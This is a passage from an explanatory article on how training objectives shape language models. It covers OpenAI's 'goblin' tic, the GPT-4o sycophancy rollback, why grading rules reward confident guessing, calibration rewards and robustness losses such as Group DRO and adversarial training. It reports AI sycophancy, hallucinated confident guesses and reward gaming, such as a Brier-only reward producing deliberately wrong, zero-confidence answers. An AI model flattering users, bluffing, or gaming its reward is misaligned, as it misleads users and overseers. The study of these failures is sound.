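The recycling here could make a quirk more common, whereas in model collapse rare material disappears. OpenAI searched the fine-tuning data for GPT-5.5 and found many examples containing "goblin" and "gremlin". It also identified mentions of raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons as tics, but found that most mentions of frogs were legitimate.

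### Why GPT-5.5 kept the habit

OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in mid-March 2026, and goblin mentions in GPT-5.4's reasoning version fell. GPT-5.5, released in April, never had the personality, but it mentioned goblins more often than GPT-5.4 did without the Nerdy personality. GPT-5.5's training had begun before OpenAI found the cause.

OpenAI described GPT-5.5 as a new base model, as Zvi Mowshowitz notes in *GPT-5.5*, which suggests that it had its own pretraining. It therefore probably did not inherit the habit from an earlier model's weights. The fine-tuning examples and any rewards that still favoured creatures are more likely sources, but OpenAI has not separated their contributions.

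Employees noticed the goblins as soon as they tested GPT-5.5 in Codex. According to an OpenAI employee quoted by Willison (2026), ChatGPT and Codex had shared one model since GPT-5.4, so a habit from ChatGPT could appear in the coding tool. OpenAI added a line to Codex's instructions that banned mentions of goblins, five other named creatures and all other animals unless they were "absolutely and unambiguously relevant". Codex's instructions are public, so journalists found the ban before OpenAI explained it on 29 April.

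### What outsiders could check

Outsiders could confirm that GPT models were mentioning goblins and similar creatures more often, but not why. Users had already discussed the habit in threads such as *Why is GPT-5.4 obsessed with Goblins?*. Arena, the website behind the Chatbot Arena votes, plotted how often successive GPT models used "goblin", "gremlin" and similar words, and confirmed the rise. Requests sent through Arena did not include an instruction to avoid mentioning creatures. *Goblin Mode, 24 Hours Later*, a post on the forum LessWrong, reproduces Arena's statement.

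The same post describes small experiments that failed to reproduce the habit. GPT-5.5 answered "giraffe" all ten times it was asked for a creature beginning with G, and it mentioned no goblins in ten answers about fantasy and adventure. The post took this as evidence against an explanation based on human feedback. But ten answers are too few to detect a rare habit, since a model that mentions goblins in 1% of its answers would produce ten without any about 90% of the time. Asking for a creature also does not test whether a model uses goblins as metaphors.

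Bogdanovici argues in *how an rl glitch accidentally transforms into internet culture* that OpenAI could trace the goblins because anyone can search for a word. The same process might spread a sentence rhythm, a type of joke or a preference for certain arguments, which a word search would not find.

### The strength of the two diagnoses

The rollback gives fairly good evidence that something in the April update made GPT-4o more sycophantic, but it reversed every change at once. OpenAI published no ablations that would isolate the effect of the thumbs-up and thumbs-down signal or show whether the changes acted together.

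The evidence about the goblins is more specific than that about sycophancy. OpenAI identified a reward that favoured words such as "goblin", followed their spread during training and found them in the next model's data. It could do this partly because the words are easy to count, whereas measuring sycophancy requires judging whether the user is right.

The link to GPT-5.5 is weaker than the link to the Nerdy reward. Finding goblins in the fine-tuning data shows that the loop could have operated, but not how much of the increase it caused. OpenAI did not report a matched training run without the Nerdy reward, and outsiders cannot repeat the audit without access to the company's rewards and training data.

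### Which fixes reached the cause

| Fix | What it changed | Whether it treated the cause |
|---|---|---|
| New system prompt for GPT-4o | Instructions at the time of use | No |
| Rollback of GPT-4o | All the April changes together | Yes for those changes, without showing which one mattered |
| Retiring the Nerdy personality | The prompt that brought out most goblins | Only partly, because the habit had spread |
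| Removing the reward that favoured goblins | Later reinforcement learning | Yes, if the audit was right |
| Filtering creature words from training data | The examples that later models imitate | Yes for the loop, but not for the original reward |
| The creature ban in Codex | Instructions at the time of use | No |

Removing the reward and filtering the data work best together. New models could still have learned the habit from old answers if OpenAI had only removed the reward. Filtering alone would have left in place a reward that could produce the habit again. OpenAI expected the combination to make goblins less common but gave no figures for a model trained with both changes from the start.

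After the GPT-4o incident, OpenAI also promised to add sycophancy tests to its release process and to let problems with a model's behaviour block a launch, even when A/B tests look good. These measures can keep a model trained on a bad reward from reaching users, though they don't fix the reward itself. They work best for faults testers already know to look for. To catch other faults, OpenAI said it would give more weight to testers' impressions, which were the only check to show any sign of the problem before the April release.

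## Next-token loss, grading rules and confident errors

Language models sometimes hallucinate, meaning they make false statements that sound plausible and confident. This can happen even when the training data contain no errors and no reward favours flattery. One cause is the pretraining loss, and another is the way developers grade answers afterwards.

### What cross-entropy favours

Pretraining minimises the average cross-entropy loss. Suppose a share q of texts continue a sentence one way and the rest continue it another way. A model that gives the first continuation probability p has an average loss of

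−q·ln p − (1 − q)·ln(1 − p)

Average cross-entropy loss is lowest when the model's probabilities, q, equal the probabilities in the data, p. If 70% of texts use the first of two continuations, a model that gives it a probability of 70% has an average loss of 0.61, and a model that gives it 99% has an average loss of 1.39. Cross-entropy therefore favours calibration, which is agreement between stated confidence and the share of answers that are right.

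A calibrated model can still produce falsehoods. Suppose it has to complete "was born on" for a person whose birthday appears nowhere in its training data. The lowest loss comes from giving each of the 365 dates a probability of about 1/365. Those probabilities are calibrated, but the date the software picks will be wrong 364 times out of 365. "I don't know" would be true, but the model gives it little probability because people rarely write it after "was born on".

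### From generating statements to classifying them

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, proved that pretrained models should make errors of this kind. Their proof connects generating true statements with the easier task of recognising them:

1. Take a finite set of plausible texts and divide it into valid texts, V, and errors, E. Assume that the training data contain only valid texts.
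2. Build a test called Is-It-Valid. Half its items come from the same distribution as the training data, and half are errors picked at random.
3. Use the language model to take the test, by labelling a text "valid" if the model gives it a probability above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of errors.
4. Compare the model's mistakes on the test with the errors it generates.

The result is

err ≥ 2·err_iiv − |V|/|E| − δ

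Here err is the probability that the model generates an error, and err_iiv is the share of test items that it misclassifies. The term δ, a weak measure of miscalibration, is the difference between the total probability that the model gives to all texts above the cut-off and the total true probability of those texts.

The factor of 2 comes from how the test mixes its items. An error above the cut-off makes up 1/(2|E|) of the test, but the model generates it with probability above 1/|E|, which is more than twice as much. The other kind of mistake is a valid text below the cut-off. If such texts make up a share b of real text, they make up b/2 of the test. A calibrated model must also put about b of its probability below the cut-off. Valid texts there can account for at most |V|/|E| of that probability, so the rest must belong to errors.

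When the texts are answers to questions, |V| becomes the largest number of valid answers to any question and |E| the smallest number of wrong ones. A birthday question has two valid answers, the right date and "I don't know", and 364 wrong ones. If a model misclassifies 20% of the test items and δ is 0.01, it must generate errors at least 38% of the time (0.40 − 2/364 − 0.01).

The bound is weak for a model with a large δ. For example, a model that always answers "I don't know" makes no errors, but it is badly calibrated as a model of text. Pretraining tends to keep δ small because δ is the slope of the loss when all the probabilities above the cut-off are scaled together. If the slope were not zero, a small rescaling would lower the loss, and training should already have made that change. Consistent with this, GPT-4's probabilities on multiple-choice questions were well calibrated after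 pretraining and less so after reinforcement learning.

### Facts that appear once

Birthdays are hard to classify because they follow no pattern. For arbitrary facts like these, Kalai and colleagues derived a bound from the singleton rate, sr, the share of the N training examples whose fact appears exactly once. With a probability of at least 99%,

err ≥ sr − 2/|E| − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

The singleton rate, the share of training examples whose fact appears only once in the data, estimates how often a new question will concern a fact the model has never seen. Removing a random example from the training data makes its fact unseen if the fact appeared only there. The estimate goes back to Alan Turing.

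For example, suppose the data contain 100 million statements of birthdays, and 20 million are about people whose birthday appears only once. The singleton rate is 0.20, the second term is 0.005 and the third is 0.015, so a perfectly calibrated model must be wrong at least 18% of the time. With one million statements and the same singleton rate, the third term grows to 0.12 and the bound falls to 8%. With 10,000 statements, the bound gives no information. The common summary, that a model hallucinates 20% of the time if 20% of facts appear only once, holds only for very large datasets. Kalai and colleagues describe a calibrated method that errs only about 20% of the time in the first example, so the bound is nearly exact for datasets of that size.

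The bound assumes that new questions come from the same distribution as the training data. It also doesn't cover every hallucination. Models often invent references to books and articles, for instance, even though these usually appear many times online. Kalai and colleagues suggest that some errors occur because the model is a poor fit for the task. DeepSeek-V3, for example, answered "2" or "3" in ten attempts to count the Ds in "DEEPSEEK", while the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 spelled out the letters and counted correctly.

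### Why right-or-wrong grading rewards guessing

Post-training could teach a model to abstain, for instance by saying "I don't know". Kalai and colleagues argue that the usual tests discourage this. If a right answer earns 1 point and anything else earns 0, even a guess with a 1% chance of being right has a higher expected score than abstaining. Of the ten popular benchmarks they reviewed, nine gave no credit for abstaining and one gave partial credit. Developers use such scores to choose data, methods and finished models, so the grading can shape a model even if it isn't part of the training reward.

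They propose stating a confidence target t in each question. A right answer earns 1 point, abstaining earns 0, and a wrong answer costs t/(1 − t). At t = 0.75 the penalty is 3 points. (The 2025 paper prints 2, but its own formula gives 3.) A model with a chance p of being right can then expect

p − 3(1 − p) = 4p − 3

points from answering, which is above zero only if p exceeds 0.75.

| Confidence target | Cost of a wrong answer | Expected score at 60% confidence | Expected score at 80% confidence |
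|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.6 | 0.8 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| 0.75 | 3 | −0.6 | 0.2 |
| 0.9 | 9 | −3.0 | −1.0 |

In a later version of the work, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, tried the rule on four commercial models, using the 4,326 short factual questions of SimpleQA. They also tested a simple safeguard, in which the model answers twice and abstains if it judges the two answers inconsistent. With no rule in the prompt, the safeguard lowered GPT-5's accuracy from 49% to 42%, so a developer who looked only at accuracy would reject it. But it raised GPT-5's score from 0.05 to 0.28 when wrong answers cost 1 point. With the rule in the prompt, the safeguard improved all four models' scores at every penalty. (With no penalty, it picked the better of the two answers instead of abstaining.)

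Without the safeguard, stating the 1-point penalty also raised GPT-5's score from 0.05 to 0.18. All four models abstained more as the penalty grew, but at penalties of 3 and 9 points, each still scored below zero without the safeguard and would have done better by abstaining on every question.

The experiment shows that the grading rule can determine which method looks better. Nobody trained a model under each rule and compared the results, so the experiment does not establish that grading made the models hallucinate.

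### Smaller models mostly ignore the stated target

In *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, Moon (2026) tested the same rule on 12 published versions of four open models with 3 to 8 billion weights, including OLMo 3, Tülu 3 and SmolLM3. At a target of 0.75, all 12 scored worse than they would have by always abstaining. On average, they abstained on 20% of questions. Adding a line that limited the reply to an answer or "I abstain" raised the average to 91%.

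Raising the target from 0.5 to 0.9 did not make the models abstain more. Abstention fell by 0.8 percentage points with the extra line and by 5.5 points without it. Some models declined a question at a low target but answered it at a higher one, which is inconsistent if their confidence stayed the same. A rise in abstention can therefore be a response to the wording rather than the stakes. *I-CALM* (2026), which also used payoffs in the prompt to encourage unchanged models to abstain, provides similar evidence. According to Moon, its reward for abstaining affected answers far more than its penalty for errors did.

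Moon then fine-tuned OLMo 3 7B to answer or abstain at targets of 0.5 and 0.9. The model answered 31% of questions at 0.5 but only 17% at the more lenient target of 0.3, which it had not seen in training. A version trained on four targets answered fewer questions at stricter targets, as it should, with 64% at 0.3, 27% at 0.5 and 5% at 0.75. But this caution was brittle, because adding "Keep your reply to a few words." before the question raised the share it answered at 0.75 from 5% to 93%. Similar training worked better on Qwen2.5-7B, though Moon tried it with only one random seed.

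### Can incentives supply missing knowledge?

*Incentives or Ontology?* (Ackermann and Emanuilov, 2025) rejects the explanation based on grading. Ackermann and Emanuilov argue that a transformer learns which words occur together, has no access to the facts those words describe, and cannot detect when it lacks a fact. On this view, rewards can make a model say "I don't know" more often but cannot teach it when to do so. As evidence, they cite their Licensing Oracle, an external program that checks each claim against a structured database and forces the model to abstain if the check fails. They report that it prevented every false answer in their tests.

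Much of this is compatible with the theorem, which applies to all language models, including transformers, and predicts errors after pretraining. Kalai and colleagues do not claim that a scoring rule can supply a missing fact such as a birthday. Their example of a system that never hallucinates combines a fixed database of answers with a calculator and outputs "I don't know" for everything else. The Licensing Oracle works on much the same principle, but neither example shows that an external database is the only remedy.

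The main disagreement is over whether a model's outputs contain usable signal about its own errors. Moon's results suggest that they do. Moon asked each model whether its own answer was correct, then used questions with known answers to convert the response into a probability that the answer was correct. Keeping only answers with a probability above 0.5 left 46% of them, and 71% of those were right. When the models had to answer every question, they were right on 35% to 61% of them.

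However, the signal is unreliable on unfamiliar questions. When Moon fitted the conversion on TriviaQA and applied it to PopQA, another set of trivia questions, at a target of 0.75, the result was worse than always abstaining. Ackermann and Emanuilov's concern about grounding is therefore partly justified under distribution shift, but their claim that the signal is absent is too strong.

### The computability argument

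In *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale*, Mohsin, Umer and colleagues (2025) argue that hallucination is mathematically inevitable. In one proof, they list all possible models and inputs, then define a "truth" that makes every model wrong somewhere by differing from the first model's answer on the first input, the second model's answer on the second input, and so on.

Another proof uses the halting problem, the question of whether a given program will ever stop. Alan Turing proved that no algorithm can answer it correctly in every case. If a model got only finitely many cases wrong, adding a table of the correct answers to those cases would produce an algorithm that solves the problem. Since that is impossible, the model must get infinitely many cases wrong.

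The halting proof requires the model to answer yes or no every time. A model that may abstain can answer the cases it can settle and decline the rest, so the proof shows that no model can answer every question correctly, but not that a model must state falsehoods. OpenAI's *Why Language Models Hallucinate* also argues that models can abstain when uncertain. The proof based on a list of models uses a "truth" designed to contradict them, so it gives no estimate of how often a model will be wrong about ordinary facts.

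The bound from Kalai and colleagues covers models that can abstain and gives an error rate, but it applies only to models that stay calibrated to their training text. Post-training can break that calibration helpfully, by teaching a model to abstain, or harmfully, by making it overconfident.

### How post-training changes calibration

Preference training tends to make models overconfident. Moon compared the four open models before and after it on 500 multiple-choice questions. Accuracy hardly changed, but overconfidence, the average probability a model gave its chosen answer minus its accuracy, rose in all four, by 9.3 percentage points on average.

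Most of the change seems to be sharpening, meaning the probabilities became more extreme. With two possible answers, a logit lead of 1 gives the leading answer a probability of 73%, and doubling the lead raises this to 88% even if the model has learned nothing new. Dividing all the logits by 2 restores the original probabilities. When Moon divided each model's logits by a single fitted number, the calibration error was almost the same before and after preference training, so the information about which answers were doubtful had largely survived.

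Reinforcement learning with right-or-wrong rewards creates a similar pressure. Suppose the evidence in a question supports answer A with 70% probability and B with 30%. If the model picks A with probability p, its expected reward is

0.7p + 0.3(1 − p) = 0.3 + 0.4p

Suppose answer A is correct 70% of the time and answer B the other 30%, and a model picks A with probability p. If a correct answer earns 1 and a wrong one earns 0, the average reward is highest at p = 1, while cross-entropy is lowest at p = 0.7. *Narrow Decision Models* (2026) describes a reward that removes this difference by subtracting the model's own probability for the answer it picked. The average reward is then 0.7 − p for A and p − 0.7 for B. Both are zero at p = 0.7, so training no longer moves p on average.

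### Adding calibration to the reward

A model that writes out its reasoning before it answers can also state its confidence as a number, and a right-or-wrong reward ignores that number. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, included it in the reward. Let c be 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and let q be the stated confidence:

reward = c − (q − c)²

The squared term is the Brier score, a standard penalty for inaccurate forecasts. If the answer has probability p of being right, the expected reward is highest at q = p, where it equals p². The model therefore maximises its expected reward by giving the answer most likely to be right and reporting that probability as its confidence.

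Some calibration penalties lack this property. If a logarithmic penalty replaces the Brier score, an answer with a 50% chance of being right has an expected reward of 0.5 − 0.69 = −0.19. A deliberately wrong answer with a stated confidence of zero earns 0, which is better.

Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on 20,000 questions from HotpotQA, which require facts from several paragraphs. For a third of the questions each, they removed none, one or both of the relevant paragraphs, so that some answers were much less certain than others. Expected calibration error is the average gap between stated confidence and accuracy across groups of answers with similar confidence. A value of 0.37 means the two differ by 37 percentage points on average.

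| Training | HotpotQA accuracy | HotpotQA calibration error | Accuracy on six other tests | Calibration error on six other tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None after pretraining | 39.7% | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.40 |
| Right-or-wrong reward | 63.0% | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.46 |
| Right-or-wrong reward, plus a second model that estimates confidence | 63.0% | 0.07 | 53.9% | 0.24 |
| Reward with Brier term | 62.1% | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.21 |

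The right-or-wrong reward lowered the calibration error on HotpotQA only because accuracy rose. The error after training was 0.37, the same as for a model that always gives 100% confidence and is right 63% of the time. The trained model's stated confidence separated right answers from wrong ones no better than chance. On the six other tests, where accuracy barely changed, calibration got worse.

The Brier term nearly eliminated the error on HotpotQA and lowered accuracy by about one point, but it left a gap of 21 points on the other tests. On mathematics problems, the calibration error was 0.10 with the Brier term and 0.26 with the right-or-wrong reward. A model first trained to imitate worked examples of reasoning about uncertainty had the best calibration in mathematics but lost considerable accuracy on other subjects.

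*On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (2026) reports a similar gain for Qwen2.5 3B. On one group of HotpotQA questions, the combined reward gave 63.2% accuracy and a calibration error of 0.04, compared with 62.7% and 0.36 for a right-or-wrong reward. When the reward was the Brier score alone, the model learned to give wrong answers and report almost no confidence in them. Accuracy fell to zero, and the calibration error fell to 0.005 because the model's low confidence matched its accuracy.

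### Has changed scoring improved released models?

The experiments on calibration rewards compare methods on reasonably equal terms. Damani and colleagues used the same starting model and reinforcement-learning method throughout, and they included a strong alternative, the separate confidence model, which did nearly as well on HotpotQA. The second paper supports the result, although it used the same family of models and the same altered dataset. The models had 3 and 7 billion weights, so neither experiment tests the method at the size of a leading commercial model.

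There is little evidence from production systems. According to *Narrow Decision Models*, the company TypeSafe trained its commercial model Jev with "reinforcement learning for calibrated decisions", but the details are not public. On SimpleQA, OpenAI's older o4-mini answers almost every question and gets more than three quarters wrong. GPT-5-mini makes far fewer errors by abstaining, though its accuracy is slightly lower. Kalai and colleagues want tests to reward this trade-off, but the two models differ in too many ways to attribute the drop in errors to a change in scoring.

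Confidence targets in the prompt have worked less well. The commercial models responded to them but remained overconfident when the penalty for wrong answers was high, and the small open models hardly responded at all. Changing the scoring has reduced overconfidence in small experiments, but its effect on confident errors in released models is unproven. Even a well-calibrated model will keep giving doubtful answers, marked as low-confidence, unless its developer or user sets a confidence threshold below which it must abstain.

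## Loss functions designed for robustness

Changing the grading rule or the reward can make a model less overconfident. Other changes to the loss are meant to reduce errors on rare groups, on deliberately altered inputs, or on data with wrong labels.

### What the average hides

Ordinary training minimises the average loss over the training set, a procedure known as empirical risk minimisation. If group g makes up a share α_g of the data and has a loss of L_g, the objective is

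average loss = Σ α_g · L_g

Suppose a spurious cue points to the right answer in 95% of the examples and to the wrong one in the other 5%. A simple model learns only its reliance on the cue, a number r between 0 and 1. Its loss is (1 − r)² on the majority and r² on the minority. The average loss, 0.95(1 − r)² + 0.05r², is lowest at r = 0.95, where the majority's loss is 0.0025 and the minority's is 0.9025. Lowering r to 0.5 would cut the minority's loss to 0.25 but raise the average from 0.0475 to 0.25, so ordinary training, which minimises the average, doesn't do it.

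If the model will only be used on data with the same mix, r = 0.95 is the right choice. *Spurious Correlations in High Dimensional Regression* (2025) proves that there is a trade-off between reliance on a cue and test loss, so using the cue can improve results on data like the training data. Even then, an error on the minority may matter more than one on the majority.

### Minimising the worst group's loss

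Group distributionally robust optimisation (Group DRO) replaces the average with the loss of the worst group:

minimise over the model's weights: max over groups g of L_g

In the example this gives r = 0.5, where both groups have a loss of 0.25. Jo, Kim and Chae (2025), in *Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets*, describe the usual way to train with this objective, which goes back to Sagawa and colleagues' work on Waterbirds:

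1. Label every training example with its group, such as "waterbird on land", and give all groups equal importance q_g.
2. Draw examples from a group and compute their loss.
3. Multiply that group's q_g by e^(η·loss), where η sets the speed of adjustment, and rescale all the q_g so that they add up to 1.
4. Update the network with the gradient multiplied by q_g, then repeat from step 2.

If two groups start with weights of 0.5 each and have losses of 0.0025 and 0.9025, one update with η = 1 changes the weights to 0.29 and 0.71. Training then concentrates on the minority group, which has the higher loss, until its loss falls to the majority's level.

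### When the network fits every example

Unlike the simple model, a large network can fit both groups at once by memorising the minority examples. Every group's training loss then approaches zero, so Group DRO has almost no loss left to reduce, even though the network still fails on new minority examples.

Sagawa and colleagues therefore tried to prevent memorisation by either stopping training early or using an unusually strong L2 penalty, which adds a multiple of the squared weights to the loss. With either change, Group DRO raised worst-group accuracy by 10 to 40 percentage points on MultiNLI and two image tasks.

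Giving minority examples more weight in an ordinary loss runs into the same problem. Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues (2020), in *An Investigation of Why Overparameterization Exacerbates Spurious Correlations*, found that this failed in networks large enough to fit all their training data, while discarding majority examples worked. They attribute this to such networks tending towards solutions that memorise fewer examples. On Waterbirds, a network that relies on the background has to memorise the 240 images whose background is misleading, and weighting them more heavily does not change their number. Cutting every group to 56 images, the size of the smallest, discards 95% of the data. The background is then misleading for 112 of the remaining 224 images, so relying on it no longer saves much memorisation.

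There is also a mathematical reason, at least for linear classifiers. If one can separate the classes perfectly, training it with cross-entropy eventually leads to the boundary farthest from the nearest examples. Giving an example ten times the weight has the same effect as including ten copies of it, and copies do not move that boundary. However, Hill, LaBonte and colleagues found in *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining* (2025) that training in practice approaches this boundary extremely slowly, so weighting can still have an effect if training stops early.

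### Invariant risk minimisation

Invariant risk minimisation (IRM), which Arjovsky and colleagues proposed in 2019, needs to know where each example came from but not which cue it contains. It divides the training data into environments, such as the hospitals that supplied the images. It then looks for features that support the same final classifier in every environment. The practical version minimises

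Σ_e [ L_e + λ · (dL_e/ds)² ]

Here L_e is the loss in environment e, λ sets the strength of the penalty, and s is a multiplier on the model's logits, held at 1. If making the model more or less confident would lower its loss in some environment, the derivative of that environment's loss with respect to s is not zero, which adds to the penalty.

Suppose the colour of a digit predicts its label 90% of the time in one environment and 80% in another, while its shape predicts the label 75% of the time in both. A model that uses colour does best with a confidence of 85%, which gives it a total loss of 0.85 across the two environments. The best shape model's total is 1.12, so ordinary training selects the colour model. But the colour model is underconfident in the first environment and overconfident in the second, so it has a penalty of 0.015, while the shape model's penalty is zero. When the penalty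 is multiplied by λ and added to the loss, the shape model has the lower total once λ exceeds about 19.

IRM depends on the cue's strength varying between environments. If colour were right 90% of the time in both environments, a model that predicted from colour with 90% confidence would incur no penalty. A network that memorises every training example also avoids the penalty, because its loss and the derivative that IRM penalises both approach zero in every environment.

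### What happened under equal tuning

In 2020 Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz tested IRM, Group DRO and other specialised methods on the DomainBed benchmark. They trained models on several kinds of images, such as photos and cartoons, then tested them on a kind the models had not seen. When every method used the same network and the same amount of tuning, ordinary training matched the specialised methods. Much of their earlier advantage had apparently come from comparisons with weak baselines.

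*Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (Delzer and Bender, 2026) reports that later benchmarks gave mixed results. Group DRO does better when the test consists of groups that were rare in training but present and labelled. The table gives worst-group accuracy from Jo and colleagues and from a 2023 benchmark quoted in *Spurious Correlation-Aware Embedding Regularization for Worst-Group Robustness* (Park, Kim and colleagues, 2025). In CelebA, a collection of celebrity photos, the model has to recognise blond hair, and few of the photos show blond men. MetaShift is another set of photos. Resampling draws underrepresented examples more often without changing the loss.

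| Data | Source | Ordinary training | Group DRO | Resampling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | Jo and colleagues | 62.6% | 90.6% | |
| Waterbirds | 2023 benchmark | 69.1% | 78.6% | 77.7% |
| CelebA | Jo and colleagues | 47.7% | 89.3% | |
| CelebA | 2023 benchmark | 62.6% | 89.0% | 87.4% |
| MetaShift | 2023 benchmark | 82.6% | 85.6% | 85.6% |

Group DRO beat ordinary training every time, but its gain on Waterbirds was 28 points in one comparison and less than 10 in the other. Resampling came within two points of Group DRO on all three data sets. Most of the benefit therefore seems to come from knowing which examples are rare rather than from the special loss.

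The protection also covers only the groups as they appeared in training. Jo and colleagues made a version of CelebA in which the blond men wore glasses in the test photos but not in the training photos. Group DRO's worst-group accuracy fell from 89.3% to 59.8%. Their method, which also trains on small worst-case changes to the network's internal features, reached 72.1%.

### Retraining only the last layer

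A spurious cue could do its damage in two places. The network may never have learned to detect the bird, or it may detect the bird and then give the background too much weight. Deep feature reweighting, the best-known form of last-layer retraining, helps to tell these apart:

1. Train the whole network in the ordinary way.
2. Freeze every layer except the last, which combines the network's features into a decision.
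3. Collect a small set of examples, preferably ones the network has not seen, with equal numbers from each group.
4. Train a new last layer on this set.

Suppose the last layer adds 1 × (bird feature) and 3 × (background feature), where each feature is +1 for water and −1 for land. A waterbird on land scores 1 − 3 = −2, so the model calls it a landbird. If retraining the last layer swaps the two weights, the score becomes 3 − 1 = +2, and the model classifies the bird correctly using the same features.

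In Jo and colleagues' comparison, last-layer retraining reached a worst-group accuracy of 90.2% on Waterbirds, almost the same as Group DRO, and a higher average accuracy (97.0% against 92.7%). On CelebA, its worst-group accuracy was 80.7%, well above ordinary training but below Group DRO. Ordinary training had therefore learned useful features of the birds and the hair, and much of the failure came from how the last layer weighted them.

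Hill and colleagues found that retraining the last layer on data with the same group balance as the training set brought no improvement over ordinary training, while retraining on better-balanced data raised worst-group accuracy sharply. Earlier work had found that retraining helped even when the new examples were as unbalanced as the training set, which would make balanced data unnecessary. The last layer's weighting goes wrong because of the proportions in the data, so fitting it again to the same proportions reproduces the error.

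Some variants that seem to work without group labels balance the groups indirectly. Automatic feature reweighting weights each example in proportion to e^(−γp), where p is the probability the original model gave to the correct answer. With γ = 4, an example with p = 0.1 counts 30 times as much as one from the same class with p = 0.95. Minority examples receive most of the extra weight because the original model does badly on them.

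### Eight images per minority group

Delzer and Bender tested these methods under much harder conditions. Most of their data sets had only 1,000 images, and in the versions shown here the cue matched the label in 98% of images, leaving eight training images and two validation images in each minority group. The exception was Follicles, a real medical collection with at least 93 training images per group. All corrections started from the same ordinarily trained ResNet-18, a small image classifier. The table shows worst-group accuracy when the true group labels were available.

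| Task, with its spurious cue | Uncorrected | Last-layer retraining | Group DRO | CFKD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brightness of a square | 1.8% | 4.8% | 50.3% | 88.3% |
| Smiling (strength of a watermark) | 7.3% | 34.1% | 4.8% | 51.2% |
| Blond hair (gender) | 38.2% | 35.8% | 39.4% | 52.1% |
| Cancer in tissue (the hospital's colour tint) | 9.2% | 23.0% | 53.9% | 45.9% |
| Maturity of follicles (their size) | 48.1% | 70.8% | 66.7% | 66.7% |

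The last column shows counterfactual knowledge distillation (CFKD), which adds data instead of changing the loss. Software alters each image until the model's prediction changes. If a teacher judges that only the cue has changed, the altered image is added to the training set with its original label. Delzer and Bender both helped develop CFKD. Their teacher was a model trained on unbiased data, an advantage the other methods did not have.

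Two choices by Delzer and Bender made the established methods look weaker than usual. They applied Group DRO to a finished model instead of training with it from the start, and they retrained the model's last layer on images already used to train it. The model usually classified those images perfectly, so the loss was close to zero and the last layer barely changed. Retraining worked better on Follicles, which had far more retraining images and where the model classified only 81.6% of them correctly.

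In Delzer and Bender's experiments, the CFKD run also changed only the last layer, and it raised worst-group accuracy on the squares from 1.8% to 88.3%. This casts doubt on their suggestion that the last layer may be the wrong place to correct a simple cue such as brightness. The features must have contained the necessary information, but the eight memorised images per group were too poor a guide to it.

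### The cost of group labels

Group DRO needs a group label for every training and validation example, while last-layer retraining needs labels only for a smaller balanced set. Both methods require someone to know the cue in advance and mark where it occurs.

Delzer and Bender tried to get the labels from spectral relevance analysis, which makes heatmaps of the pixels that influenced each decision and sorts similar heatmaps into clusters. The labels were nearly perfect for the squares, but the method gave no usable labels for four of the nine data sets. For smiling faces, only 20% of the 30 images it put into one minority group belonged there. Fully automatic clustering almost never worked, so a person had to draw the clusters by hand.

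Correcting a model with bad labels can be worse than not correcting it. On a second version of the cancer data, Group DRO reached a worst-group accuracy of 75.6% with true labels but 38.6% with the heatmap labels, while the uncorrected model reached 42.1%. It is also hard to choose a good model with two validation images per minority group, because the measured accuracy for each of these groups can only be 0%, 50% or 100%.

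Having several cues makes the problem worse. In *Mitigating Clever Hans Strategies in Image Classifiers through Generating Counterexamples*, Bender, Delzer and colleagues (2025) point out that each cue splits the data into smaller groups. With two classes, one yes-or-no cue gives four groups and five give 64, many of which may be empty.

### Training on worst-case perturbations

Adversarial training protects against deliberate attacks that change an image too little for a person to notice. It minimises the average of each example's worst loss within a permitted set of changes:

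average over examples of: max over changes δ, with every |δ_i| ≤ ε, of loss(x + δ, y)

For each image, the software first changes the pixel values in the direction that raises the loss most, usually in several small steps, and caps any change at ε. The optimiser then updates the network using the altered image and its original label.

Tiny changes to an input matter because their effects add up. A 32-by-32 colour image has 3,072 values. If a linear model gives each of them a weight of +0.01 or −0.01, changing one value by 8/255 (8 of the 255 brightness steps) moves the score by only 0.0003, but changing every value by that amount in the most harmful direction moves it by 0.96.

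Bunzel (2026), in *VanillaBench*, compared 186 adversarially trained image models, the newest from 2024, with ordinary models of the same or a similar architecture. CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 are collections of small photos with 10 and 100 classes. Robust accuracy is accuracy under AutoAttack, a standard combination of four attacks. The figures are averages over the models:

| Data and permitted change | Robust accuracy | Accuracy on clean images | Cost in clean accuracy |
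|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, each value by up to 8/255 | 53.4% | 87.5% | 7.6 points |
| CIFAR-10, total length up to 0.5 | 76.4% | 91.8% | 3.5 points |
| CIFAR-100, each value by up to 8/255 | 32.1% | 66.6% | 17.5 points |
| ImageNet, each value by up to 4/255 | 46.7% | 73.1% | 8.5 points |

The most robust CIFAR-10 model at 8/255 had a robust accuracy of 75.3% and a clean accuracy of 93.6%, while the best ordinary model had a clean accuracy of 99.5%. About half of the comparisons used a related architecture because nobody had published a figure for the exact one. With exact matches only, the gap in clean accuracy on CIFAR-100 falls to 14.0 points. The ordinary models also had different training recipes, so the gap is an estimate of how much adversarial training lowers clean accuracy rather than the result of an ablation. *Robust Alignment* (2026) reports a better balance of clean and robust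 accuracy than nine earlier methods, using a small network on CIFAR-100.

The objective does not train the network to resist changes outside the permitted set, and even two sets of tiny changes can differ greatly. A change of 8/255 to every value of a CIFAR-10 image has a total length of 1.74 (the square root of the sum of the squared changes), far above the limit of 0.5 in the table's second row. A change of length 0.5 can be made to a single value, moving it by about 16 times the 8/255 limit. Training against one kind of attack therefore does not cover the other.

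Replacing a land background with water lies far outside both sets. *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, the study that introduced effective robustness, found that robustness to artificial changes often gives little or no robustness to natural shifts.

### Wrong labels

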